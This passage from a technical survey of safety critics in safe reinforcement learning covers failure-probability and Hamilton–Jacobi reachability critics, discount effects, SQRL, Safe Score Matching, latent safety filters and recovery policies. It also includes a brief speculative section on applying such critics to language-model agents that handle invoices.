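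To address this, they added a goal and trained the network to predict the probability of reaching it before failing. The value is 1 at the goal, 0 at a failure, and equal to the next state's value everywhere else. The fixed values at the goal and at failure determine the rest without a discount, provided that every run eventually reaches one or the other. On Hopper, this version wrongly rejected almost no safe states. It is less suitable for a machine that must run indefinitely.

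When the equation includes a goal, a discount shrinks the probability of success instead of the probability of failure, so the estimate becomes too cautious rather than too optimistic. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared discounted estimates with the true probability and found that a compensation factor made them significantly less conservative.

Another way to avoid the discount is to use episodes of a fixed length. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) estimates the probability that the whole episode stays within its cost limit, and multiplies each reward by it. An action that always breaks the limit then gets no reward. But in one of the paper's examples, an action that breaks the limit half the time still scores much higher than a safe one because its original reward is so large. *SCPO* therefore raises the probability to a power $k$. As $k$ grows, only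 actions that are certain to be safe keep their reward.

### Whose failures the critic predicts

The next action $a'$ in the Bellman equation comes from a policy, and the critic predicts the failures of that policy. Suppose a robot slows down near a wall. An early policy that acts almost at random often still crashes from there, so the next state might have a value of 0.6. Slowing down then gets a value of $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, and the critic rejects it. Under a policy that then brakes, the next state might have a value of 0.02, and slowing down gets 0.014.

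SQRL builds on Soft Actor-Critic, which learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that includes the behaviour of every earlier policy. A safety critic trained on the whole buffer would overestimate the risk of careful actions that earlier policies had followed with reckless ones. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the policy that it has already filtered. After a careful action, this policy continues to act carefully, so the training target gives a more realistic estimate of the risk.

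The definition is circular because the critic limits which actions the filtered policy may take, and those actions determine what the critic learns. Fontanari and colleagues criticise this construction because it required corrections in practice. Early in training, the critic predicted failure for most actions and wrongly rejected safe ones that would have led to more reward. To address this, Srinivasan and colleagues drew the next action in the Bellman target from the unfiltered policy, although they still collected the data with the filtered one.

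With the unfiltered policy in the target, the critic's predictions can include failures that the filter would have prevented. Suppose that in the next state the policy brakes with a probability of 75% and coasts with a probability of 25%. Braking is safe, and coasting leads to a crash one step later, so coasting has a value of 0.7. The filter would block coasting, so the current action has a value of zero under the filtered policy. With the unfiltered policy in the target, its value is $0.7 \times 0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.12$, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects it even though the filter would have prevented the crash.

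Srinivasan and colleagues also kept a smaller buffer of recent episodes for the critic. They found this improved the failure estimates, presumably because the data matched the current policy more closely.

A similar mismatch arises in *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which pre-trains a critic on previously collected data that consist largely of violations. The critic's predictions initially fit the policy that collected those data, so they are too pessimistic for a new one. Luo and colleagues consider this desirable, because the agent starts cautiously and the predictions become less pessimistic as the critic learns from the new policy's behaviour. They also point out that all such critics face a dilemma, because the agent is meant to prevent failures but also learns from the ones it causes.

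### Pre-training where failures are acceptable

SQRL deals with this dilemma by pre-training the agent on a simpler or safer version of the task, for example in a simulator or with a slow robot under supervision.

In the published pseudocode, pre-training alternates between improving the task policy and training the critic. The agent first acts for a number of steps and improves its task policy with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards the policy for acting randomly as well as for doing the task, so it tries many different actions. The agent then runs several episodes with the filtered policy, and the critic learns from these. Pre-training took 50,000 steps for the navigation task, and 500,000 for the quadruped task and 1 million for the cube task described below.

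The filter sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and rescales the others:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy chooses between three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their critic values are 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter removes the first action. The other two now have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

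A robot with continuous actions has too many options to list, so SQRL samples candidate actions from the policy and discards those whose predicted probability of failure is above the threshold. It then picks one of the rest, favoring those with higher probability under the policy. Unlike a safety layer, this procedure cannot construct a safe action that was not among the samples. If only 2% of the actions sampled from the policy are acceptable, a set of ten candidates will contain no acceptable action about 82% of the time.

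In that case, SQRL takes the candidate with the lowest critic value, which is the least risky one but may still be dangerous. In the SQRL experiments, these fallback actions typically stabilised the robot but kept it from earning much more reward in that episode. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* uses the same kind of fallback.

During pre-training, SQRL picks actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies. If the critic has underestimated the risk, the agent fails and the failure label corrects the estimate. On a real machine this would be a poor strategy, because a small error in the predicted risk matters most for these actions.

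The thresholds and discounts also have to come from this phase, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe. The chosen values must then also suit the new task.

### Fine-tuning on the new task

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained policy and gives it a new reward. The filter now screens every action. In addition, the policy's objective gets the term

$$\nu\,\big(\epsilon - Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big),$$

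where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training. It rises when the critic's values exceed the threshold on average and falls when they are below it. Unlike the usual Lagrangian rule, which relies on measured cost, SQRL uses the predicted risk, so the penalty can grow before any failure happens.

This term is meant to train the policy to propose actions that the filter will accept. Without it, the policy could come to depend on the filter, as policies behind a safety layer often do.

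The pseudocode for fine-tuning does not update the critic, although Srinivasan and colleagues say their method can adapt alongside the policy. A fixed critic still predicts the failures of the pre-training policy in the pre-training environment. In a test on the quadruped, training the critic online led to fewer falls in pre-training and significantly more reward in fine-tuning, which they attributed to a less pessimistic critic.

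### Results in simulation

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. They compared it with Soft Actor-Critic alone and with four earlier safe learning methods, one based on Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm. All methods went through the same pre-training and fine-tuning.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal despite random disturbances to its movements. The direct route crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and a longer route went around them. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL did so safely, falling in about 1% of cases during fine-tuning.

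The second task used a model of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. It learned to run at 0.3 metres per second in pre-training and then had to reach 0.4 in fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with Soft Actor-Critic alone. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, because falls cut episodes short and disrupted the other method's training. If the 5% refers to episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times with SQRL, since fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps and no episode was longer than 500. That count excludes falls during pre-training.

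In the third task, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. The required rotation was 90 degrees in pre-training and 135 degrees in fine-tuning. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but Soft Actor-Critic performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the filtered policy could be too cautious for this task. This would make sense if the larger rotation requires movements that looked risky during pre-training.

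In the navigation task, the agent took the long way around the lava when the threshold was 0.05 and went straight between the pits when it was 0.2. The threshold therefore controlled how much risk the agent took, at least in a task with two clearly different routes.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Soft Actor-Critic with a tuned penalty for violations outperformed both SQRL and Recovery RL. The paper suggests that this may be because its version of Soft Actor-Critic automatically adjusts the policy's randomness. The settings for Recovery RL also made its critic give little weight to later failures. *Learning Barrier Certificates* used a discount factor of 0.6, chosen from a search between 0.5 and 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5. With these settings, even an exact critic accepts an action that leads to certain failure two steps later,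 because the action's value is only 0.36.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a variant of SQRL on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The critic predicted the failures of a policy that always tries to minimise risk, and this policy took over whenever the filter intervened. The table shows the results of 50 runs for each setting.

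| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 34 | 14 | 2 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 4 | 11 | 35 |

Halving the threshold prevented only three more accidents, a difference that could be due to chance in 50 runs, and made the robot almost useless. Nakamura and colleagues call the method extremely sensitive to the threshold. An engineer would struggle to predict such a change from the numbers alone. When failure is certain, halving the threshold makes the critic flag it only two steps earlier if the discount is 0.7, but 69 steps earlier if it is 0.99.

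### A theorem with four assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee. It states that every policy that occurs during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\epsilon$, as long as four assumptions hold:

- **Exact critic:** after pre-training, the critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action it has experienced.
- **Minimum failure probability:** an action either cannot lead directly to a failure or does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.
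- **Data coverage:** the pre-training data cover all states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
- **Available safe action:** in every state that is not a failure, some action leads to another state that is not a failure.

The proof concerns the last step before a failure. Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$, so an exact critic gives it a high value and the filter removes it. Another action is always available, so the policy never has to take the removed one. This argument is meant to cover new policies too, although the critic learned to predict the failures of an earlier policy.

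The argument fails in some cases because the critic multiplies the failure probability by the discount before the filter compares it with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption. But if the discount is 0.7 and there is no later risk, the action's value is 0.084, so the filter accepts it. For the argument to hold, the minimum probability would have to be $\epsilon/\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, or about 14% in this example.

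Many machines violate the minimum in either form. If random disturbances push an agent sideways by varying amounts, its chance of falling off a bridge rises gradually from zero as it moves towards the edge, so at some positions the chance will be 1% or 5%.

The assumption about safe actions is even more restrictive. The proof requires an action that cannot lead directly to a failure, and a robot that is 1 metre from a wall and needs 2 metres to stop eventually reaches a state without one. The formal version of the assumption requires only a non-zero probability of reaching another state that is not a failure. A state where every action has a 50% chance of failure meets this weaker requirement, but the filter would reject every action there.

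If every state had such an action, a perfect one-step classifier would be enough to keep the agent safe forever. The theorem therefore does not cover delayed, unavoidable failures, which are the main reason for using a critic that predicts failures more than one step ahead.

An engineer who knows the machine well can check these two assumptions, since they concern its physics. But no one can show that a trained neural network meets the assumptions of an exact critic and data coverage. A low training loss does not show this, because the loss compares the network's estimate for one state with its own delayed estimate for the next, and both can be wrong in a consistent way. In the undiscounted case, for example, a network that outputs 1 for every state and action has a loss of zero.

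Coverage is just as hard to establish. In a continuous space the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the critic has to generalise. Fine-tuning is also meant to teach the agent new behaviour. One version of the quadruped experiment also increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25%. A critic that was exact for the old friction would generally be wrong for the new one, even for states and actions in its training data.

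Srinivasan and colleagues state that they make these assumptions for the analysis and not in the experiments, and they list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as future work. *FAITH*, whose safety critic predicts a different quantity, states that such a critic's output is not a formal certificate because of both approximation error and the discount.

Fontanari and colleagues used a critic without a discount as a filter for a faster Hopper policy. The filter handed control to the policy the critic had learned from whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. Every run began in a state where the prediction was above that level. With the same level of disturbance as in training, 97.2% of the runs succeeded with the filter, compared with 90.8% without it. Even with the filter, the robot failed almost three times as often as the 1% limit allowed. Fontanari and colleagues attribute this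 to the faster policy visiting states that differed from those in the training data.

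## Safety Q-functions that predict the worst future violation

Some safety critics predict the worst future violation instead of the probability of failure. They use a violation function $h(s)$, which is positive when a state breaks the constraint and negative when the state keeps it, and predict the largest value that $h$ will reach from now on. This lets them learn from how close each run came to failure. A critic that predicts the probability of failure learns only from whether the robot failed, so it learns the same from a run in which the robot stops a centimetre from a wall as from one in which it stops a metre away.

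The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Its classical methods store a value for every cell of a grid over the state space. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit of these methods at about five continuous state variables. With 100 cells per variable, a five-variable grid has 10 billion cells.

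Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) replaced the grid with reinforcement learning in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. They checked their Q-learning results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

### The largest violation after each action

Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second and choosing an action once a second. Let $h$ be minus the distance to the wall, and treat the wall as a line that the robot can cross. If the robot brakes fully, it stops 1 metre short of the line, so the largest value of $h$ is −1. If it coasts for one second and then brakes fully, it stops 1 metre past the line, so the largest value is +1. The critic should therefore give braking a value of −1 and coasting a value of +1.

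The largest number in a sequence is either the first one or the largest of the rest. This gives a Bellman equation with a maximum where the usual one has a sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\left(h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The minimum means that after action $a$, the agent chooses the actions that keep the worst violation smallest. If the robot coasts, it reaches a state 1 metre from the wall, where even the best action, full braking, has a value of +1. The value of coasting is therefore $\max(-3, 1) = 1$.

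The sign of $Q$ shows which actions are safe. If $Q(s,a) \le 0$, the current state satisfies the constraint and the next state has at least one action with a value of zero or less. Taking such an action at every step therefore satisfies the constraint forever. The states that have such an action form the largest control-invariant set. The value also measures the safety margin, so a value of −1 means that the robot can stay at least 1 metre from the wall.

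Sources differ in their sign convention. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies this kind of critic to humanoid robots, treats positive values as dangerous, as this section does. *CrossSafe* (2026) defines failure as $h$ below zero, so higher values are safer, and the maximum and minimum are swapped. Hsu and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. An engineer who combined the equation from one source with $h$ from another could get a critic that rates the most dangerous actions as the safest.

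### Why the equation needs a discount

Without a discount, this equation can have many solutions, like the failure-probability equation. For a robot parked safely 3 metres from the wall, it becomes $Q = \max(-3, Q)$, which is true for any $Q$ of −3 or more. If a network has wrongly learned a value of +5 for this state, training on the equation will never correct it.

Fisac and colleagues added a discount, which gives the equation that most later work uses:

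$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma_{\text{safe}})\,h(s) + \gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\max\left(h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

For the parked robot, the only solution is now −3. The discount makes the update a contraction, meaning it shrinks the gap between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor. Suppose two estimates of $Q$ differ by at most 8 in any state. Their minimums over actions also differ by at most 8, and taking the maximum with the same $h(s)$ cannot increase the gap. The update then multiplies the gap by $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, so with a discount of 0.9 the new estimates differ by at most 7.2.

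Repeated updates therefore lead to the same solution from any starting point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states this result for all bounded Q-functions and applies it to cars. The result requires exact updates of every state and action, so it does not extend to neural networks trained on samples.

A high discount factor makes learning slower. The wrong value of +5 for the parked robot turns negative after 10 updates with a discount factor of 0.9, but after 981 updates with 0.999.

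### Failures beyond the reach of the discount

Hsu and colleagues interpret the discount as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ it ends immediately, and only the current value of $h$ counts. If a robot hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it, the discount lowers the predicted violation because the episode might end before the crash.

Suppose a failure has become unavoidable, $h$ is −1 at every step before it, and $h$ is +1 when it happens. The value at the failure is 1. One step earlier it is

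$$(1-\gamma_{\text{safe}})(-1) + \gamma_{\text{safe}}(1) = 2\gamma_{\text{safe}} - 1,$$

and $k$ steps earlier it is $2\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k - 1$. With a discount of 0.9, this is 0.06 six steps before the failure and −0.04 seven steps before it. From seven steps out, an exact critic classifies the doomed state as safe.

| Discount | Value 6 steps before failure | Value 20 steps before failure | Classified as safe from |
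|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.76 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 693 steps |

Hsu and colleagues therefore started with a low discount and raised it gradually towards 1. With a low discount, the network quickly learns roughly correct values for nearby dangers, and raising the discount then extends those values to more distant dangers. They reported that deep reinforcement learning could approximate the true solution as long as the discount rose slowly.

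The failure label also affects how early a critic can recognise an unavoidable failure. If $h$ is $M$ at a failure instead of 1, the value $k$ steps earlier is $(M+1)\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k - 1$. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set $h$ to 25 at failures and −1 elsewhere in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. With a discount of 0.9, an exact critic would then recognise an unavoidable failure up to 30 steps ahead, compared with six when $M = 1$.

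When $h$ takes only two values, −1 for safe states and $M$ for failures, this critic is equivalent to a failure-probability critic. Adding 1 to its value and dividing by $M+1$ gives the discounted probability of failure under the best avoiding behaviour. Rejecting actions with a value above zero is then the same as using a safety threshold of $1/(M+1)$, which is 50% for $M=1$ and 3.8% for $M=25$. The engineer therefore sets the safety threshold by choosing $M$, even though the cut-off on the critic's value is always zero.

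Two papers object to the discount itself. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that Fisac and colleagues added it in an ad hoc way. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted equations achieve contraction by changing what the value means. It proposes an update that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place, and its numerical results closely matched classical solutions.

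Adding a goal makes the discount's error conservative, as it does for the failure-probability critic. In Hsu and colleagues' equation for reaching a goal without failing on the way, an episode that ends early counts as a failure unless the robot is already at the goal. With labels of −1 at the goal and +1 elsewhere, a state $k$ steps from a safely reachable goal has a value of $1 - 2\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k$. With a discount of 0.9, the critic wrongly rejects states seven or more steps from the goal. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any discount, an exact critic never accepts a state from which the robot can't reach the goal safely. They also note that the safety-only equation lacks this guarantee.

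*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses another value with a goal. It gives a reward of $\beta^k$ if the system first reaches a known safe set after $k$ steps without breaking a constraint. For a fixed policy, this value is positive in the same states with or without the discount $\beta$. But if $\beta$ is 0.99 and the safe set is 500 steps away, the value is about 0.007, and a neural network's approximation error could easily hide the difference between that and zero.

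### Compared with a failure-probability critic

| | Failure probability | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|
| Label | failure or no failure | signed measure $h$, such as a distance |
| Behaviour assumed after the action | that of a particular policy | the best avoiding behaviour |
| Signal from a run without failures | no failure occurred | how close the run came to one |
| Random outcomes | predicts their probability | needs an extended equation |
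| Cut-off | a threshold $\epsilon$ | zero |

SQRL's critic can reject a careful action because a reckless policy often crashes afterwards. The worst-violation critic avoids this problem because its target uses the best next action, whatever the policy did in the recorded data. Its values therefore do not go out of date when the task policy improves.

This also makes it suitable for learning from a fixed dataset. Keswani and colleagues train the critic before the policy and never let the agent explore. They estimate the minimum only from actions in the dataset, because a minimum over all actions would favour untested actions whose danger the network underestimates. They report that the resulting policies met the cost limits on every task they evaluated in a benchmark of recorded data.

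A value below zero means only that a safe continuation exists, so the task policy can still hit the wall if it brakes now and accelerates again a second later. The system therefore has to check every action or have an avoiding policy ready to take over. *λ-Reachability* gives a version of the equation for a fixed policy, which replaces the minimum with the value of that policy's own action. This version predicts the worst violation under that policy, but becomes outdated when the policy changes.

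If the data include no violations, every recorded $h$ is negative, so even with the denser signal the critic can assign positive values only by extrapolating. Binary labels provide none of this signal's extra information.

### Random disturbances and opponents

The equation assumes that each action has one outcome. If training data come from a machine with random outcomes, fitting the critic by least squares averages over them. Suppose an action leads to a crash 1 metre past the line in 10% of cases, and keeps the robot at least 2 metres from the wall in the rest. Without a discount, its average value is

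$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -1.7,$$

so the critic classifies the action as safe. The probability of a crash would have to exceed two thirds before the average turned positive. A failure-probability critic would give the action a value of about 0.1, which the engineer could compare with an acceptable risk.

One solution from control theory is to treat the disturbance as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. The action then gets the value of the crash, +1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a discounted equation with both an opponent and random outcomes. The engineer has to decide how strong the opponent may be, because no state is safe if it can push the robot with any force.

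*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that methods that account for disturbances must learn an additional model or a policy for the disturbance. An experiment by Hsu and colleagues shows that a learned opponent can be too weak. They trained an attacking car to reach a target and a defending car to catch it. They then replaced the learned defender with a search through $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences of actions. In 33% of the sampled states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, the search found a way to stop the attacker. If the defender represented a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a slippery road, a critic trained against it would wrongly classify many of these states as safe.

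Hsu and colleagues also compared their critic's predictions with what happened when they ran the learned policy. The table shows how often the critic predicted success where the policy failed and how often it predicted failure where the policy succeeded.

| Task | False success | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
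| Attacker and defender | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The discount should in theory make this critic too cautious, since it predicts reaching a goal, but the rate of false success was higher on every task. Some of these errors may occur because the policy failed to find an available safe route, but that matters little to someone who relies on the critic and has only this policy.

For the two cars, Hsu and colleagues reduced false successes to zero by simulating the learned policy from each state instead of relying on the critic's value. This method rules out false successes by construction, provided the simulator is accurate.

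### Safe Score Matching

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) use this critic to train the task policy itself. Their method, *Safe Score Matching*, is designed for situations in which the safe actions form separate groups. For example, a drone flying towards a pillar can pass it on the left or on the right. Many policies draw their actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If such a policy covers both routes, it also gives a high probability to flying straight into the pillar.

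Li and colleagues use a diffusion policy instead. It starts from a random action and refines it in several steps, five in their experiments, so different random starts can lead to different routes. They train the network that makes these refinements to move actions in the direction

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\nabla_a Q_r(s,a) & \text{if } \min_{a'} Q(s,a') \le 0 \text{ and } Q(s,a) \le 0\\ -\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a) & \text{if } \min_{a'} Q(s,a') > 0 \end{cases}$$

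where $Q_r$ is the ordinary reward critic, $Q$ is the safety critic, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each pull. If the state is safe, safe actions move towards higher reward. If no safe action is left, all actions move towards a smaller violation. In the remaining case, where the state is safe but the action isn't, the implementation for the drone and aircraft tasks also moves the action towards a smaller violation. Reward and safety therefore never compete within one sum, as they do in Lagrangian methods.

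The minimum over actions has no formula, so the method takes one action from the policy, adds seven random variations and uses the lowest critic value among the eight. If the critic is fixed, this can only overestimate the danger, because the best action may not be among the eight. But training also uses these minimums as targets, and the resulting errors can go in either direction.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a drone that follows a circle within a narrow band of heights, a drone that flies to a target position, and an F-16 that must hold a low altitude. For the F-16, $h$ is the largest of six scaled violations, including altitude, pitch and roll rate, so a single critic covers all the limits. The safety discount was 0.999. With labels of equal size, that discount is high enough to recognise an unavoidable failure 692 steps ahead, which is longer than any episode in these tasks.

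The method followed the circle most accurately, ended closest to the target position and stabilised the F-16 most often. Its predictions of safe starting states were also the most precise on the target-position and F-16 tasks. On the circle task, it classified the fewest states as safe, and RESPO, an earlier method with a reachability critic, made more precise predictions.

Li and colleagues also ran two tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward but must stay below a speed limit. The table shows the average reward and the average number of steps above the limit per 1,000-step episode.

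| Method | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: steps too fast | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: steps too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |

CAL and ALGD limit the expected cost, and Li and colleagues gave them a budget of 25 steps above the limit. Neither method had a reason to reduce violations to zero, so the comparison shows the difference between the two goals more than how well each method achieves its own. The comparison with RAC is more informative, because RAC also uses a reachability critic. In two of RAC's five HalfCheetah runs, the multiplier that weighs safety against reward fell to about zero, so the policy's training gave the critic's predictions almost no weight, and the robot broke the speed limit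 at almost every step.

Results on a navigation task suggest that much of Safe Score Matching's improvement comes from its diffusion policy, and that adding the reachability critic makes only a small difference. A diffusion policy trained with an ordinary Lagrangian cost and a budget of zero earned a reward of 36.3 with a cost of 1.27, while Safe Score Matching earned 36.1 with a cost of 1.00. A policy with a normal distribution and the same Lagrangian cost earned 29.0 with a cost of 5.67.

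The method aims for zero violations but doesn't always achieve this. On the task with the target position, the standard version, which uses eight candidate actions, broke a constraint in 2.2% of 500 test episodes. With 32 candidates, the method broke none, but the drone ended further from its target on average. Zero violations in 500 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. With random variations of other sizes, using more candidates did not consistently reduce violations.

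Training on the speed-limit tasks began with 30,000 steps of random actions, and violations peaked within the first 100,000 steps, so the method offers safety after convergence rather than during training. Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it depends on a learned critic. They derive a safety margin from a bound on the critic's error, but have no way to establish that bound. Their analysis also assumes that the outcomes of actions are deterministic.

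### Learning from camera images

A violation function is hard to write down for some failures, such as a robot spilling the water it pours, and engineers may be unable to simulate the liquid accurately enough to train in a simulator. Nakamura and colleagues designed latent safety filters for such cases. These learn everything the reachability equation needs from data, in three parts:

- A world model compresses camera images into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and predicts how each action will change it.
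- A classifier takes $z$ and returns a score that is negative for failures. With the sign reversed, this score serves as $h(z)$.
- A safety critic learns from sequences of actions that the world model imagines, with $z$ in place of the state $s$.

In the pouring example, the world model could predict that tilting the jug further will spill water on the table a few steps later. The classifier would label the predicted outcome as a spill, and the Bellman equation would carry the positive value back to the tilt that made it unavoidable. The robot spills nothing while the critic trains, but the method needs recordings of real spills beforehand, because neither the world model nor the classifier can learn what a spill looks like without examples.

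The method does not depend on a particular world model. Nakamura and colleagues used one that learns by reconstructing the camera images and another, DINO-WM, that learns to predict each next step from the true previous steps instead of from its own predictions. *CrossSafe* extends the same approach to robots with different bodies.

If the classifier is trained only on labels for whether an image shows a failure, a score of −2 need not mean twice as much room as a score of −1, so the critic's value can't be read as a physical margin. Only its sign remains useful, and the sign's accuracy depends on which images the classifier counts as failures. If the classifier detects only large puddles, even an exact critic would allow every action that spills a few drops.

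Each part can also introduce errors. A world model trained without data on glass jugs might predict that water stays inside one at any angle, and the critic would then learn that tilting the jug is safe.

### Language-model agents

The same approach could in principle apply to language-model agents that write messages and operate other programs. *Human–AI Safety* (2024) argues that AI research lacks a mature framework for analysing the feedback loops between AI systems and their users. It proposes a roadmap for combining safety methods from control theory with the general representations that generative AI learns, so that a system could anticipate and avoid hazards in its interactions with people.

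For example, suppose an agent manages a company's invoices, and a fraudster posing as a supplier sends it new bank details. The state would include the conversation so far and the company's records. An action would be a message or a command, such as changing the supplier's bank details. The failure would be a payment to the fraudster, and $h$ could be −1 before the payment and +1 after it.

Like a one-step safety layer, a filter that checks each output separately could miss harm that occurs later. For example, it might allow a change to a supplier's bank details because the change is routine and moves no money, even if the next automatic payment would then go to a fraudster. A critic trained with the reachability equation could predict that loss when evaluating the change.

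However, because of the minimum in the equation, the value of the change would depend on the best avoiding behaviour. As long as the agent could still restore the old details before the payment, that behaviour would prevent the loss, so the value would be below zero. The mistake would be reversible, but an agent that believed the fraudster would have no reason to reverse it. The system would need either a separate recovery policy that restored the details as soon as the critic's value approached zero, or a critic that predicted what this particular agent would do.

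Other parts of the equation would also be harder to fill in than for a robot. There are too many possible messages to search, so the minimum would have to be taken over a sample of candidates, as in Safe Score Matching. The next state would depend on another person's reply, which may be random or hostile. The most important part of the state, whether the sender is really the supplier, doesn't appear in the text.

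## Turning a safety critic's score into an action

If a safety critic gives a robot's proposed action a value of 0.3 and the safety threshold is 0.1, the robot needs a different action. SQRL draws other actions from the policy and rejects any whose value is above the threshold, which works only if the policy proposes an acceptable action often enough. The table lists four other methods.

| Method | Needs while running | Work for each action | If it finds no safe action |
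|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery policy takes over | critic and second policy | one critic value, sometimes a recovery action | carries out the recovery action anyway |
| Lagrangian penalty in training | policy only | none | does not check |
| Small steps down the critic's slope | critic | up to 20 slopes | carries out the last action it reached |
| Shield that solves for a correction | five critics, in one version also a dynamics model | one slope and a formula | returns an action that misses the limit |

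### Handing over to a recovery policy

In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two policies. The task policy learns from the reward alone, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's value. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent carries out

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

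State-action pairs above the threshold form the recovery set. The critic predicts failures under the two policies combined, so if the recovery policy can still prevent a crash after a risky action, an exact critic gives that action a low value and the agent carries it out.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free policy is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest critic value. The model-based policy learns to predict the next state and searches for the sequence of 5 to 15 actions with the lowest total risk. On tasks without camera images, it tries 2,000 sequences before every recovery action, so it takes far more computation than the model-free policy.

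Both the critic and the recovery policy are pre-trained on recorded data that includes failures. For the navigation tasks, the team placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper has to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, the team guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. This produced 20,000 steps, of which 363 broke the constraint. Recovery RL still performed well on this task with only 1,000 recorded steps, but did much worse without any pre-training.

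When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy's replay buffer stores the proposed action together with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced. If the task policy proposes pushing the gripper forward and the recovery policy lifts it instead, the buffer records that pushing forward lifted the gripper. This record is physically wrong, but it correctly describes what happens whenever the task policy makes that proposal. It treats the recovery policy as part of the environment, so action aliasing can occur here too. The critic and recovery policy learn from a separate buffer that stores the actions the robot carried out.

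Without this relabelling, the gripper rarely completed its task. *SafeExplorer* (2026) accepts the rule for off-policy Q-learning, which can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. However, it argues that the rule biases on-policy methods such as PPO, which update the policy from its own latest actions.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and five earlier safe learning methods on six simulated tasks. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations during training, after adding one to both. An agent with 499 successes scores 100 if it had 4 violations and 10 if it had 49. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method.

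Most of the other methods used the same kind of safety critic, pre-trained on the same data, so the comparison mainly tests how each method used its critic. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold for Recovery RL and reused them for the other methods, which probably gave Recovery RL an advantage. On the block-lifting task, only the model-based recovery policy clearly beat the other methods. The team suspects that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

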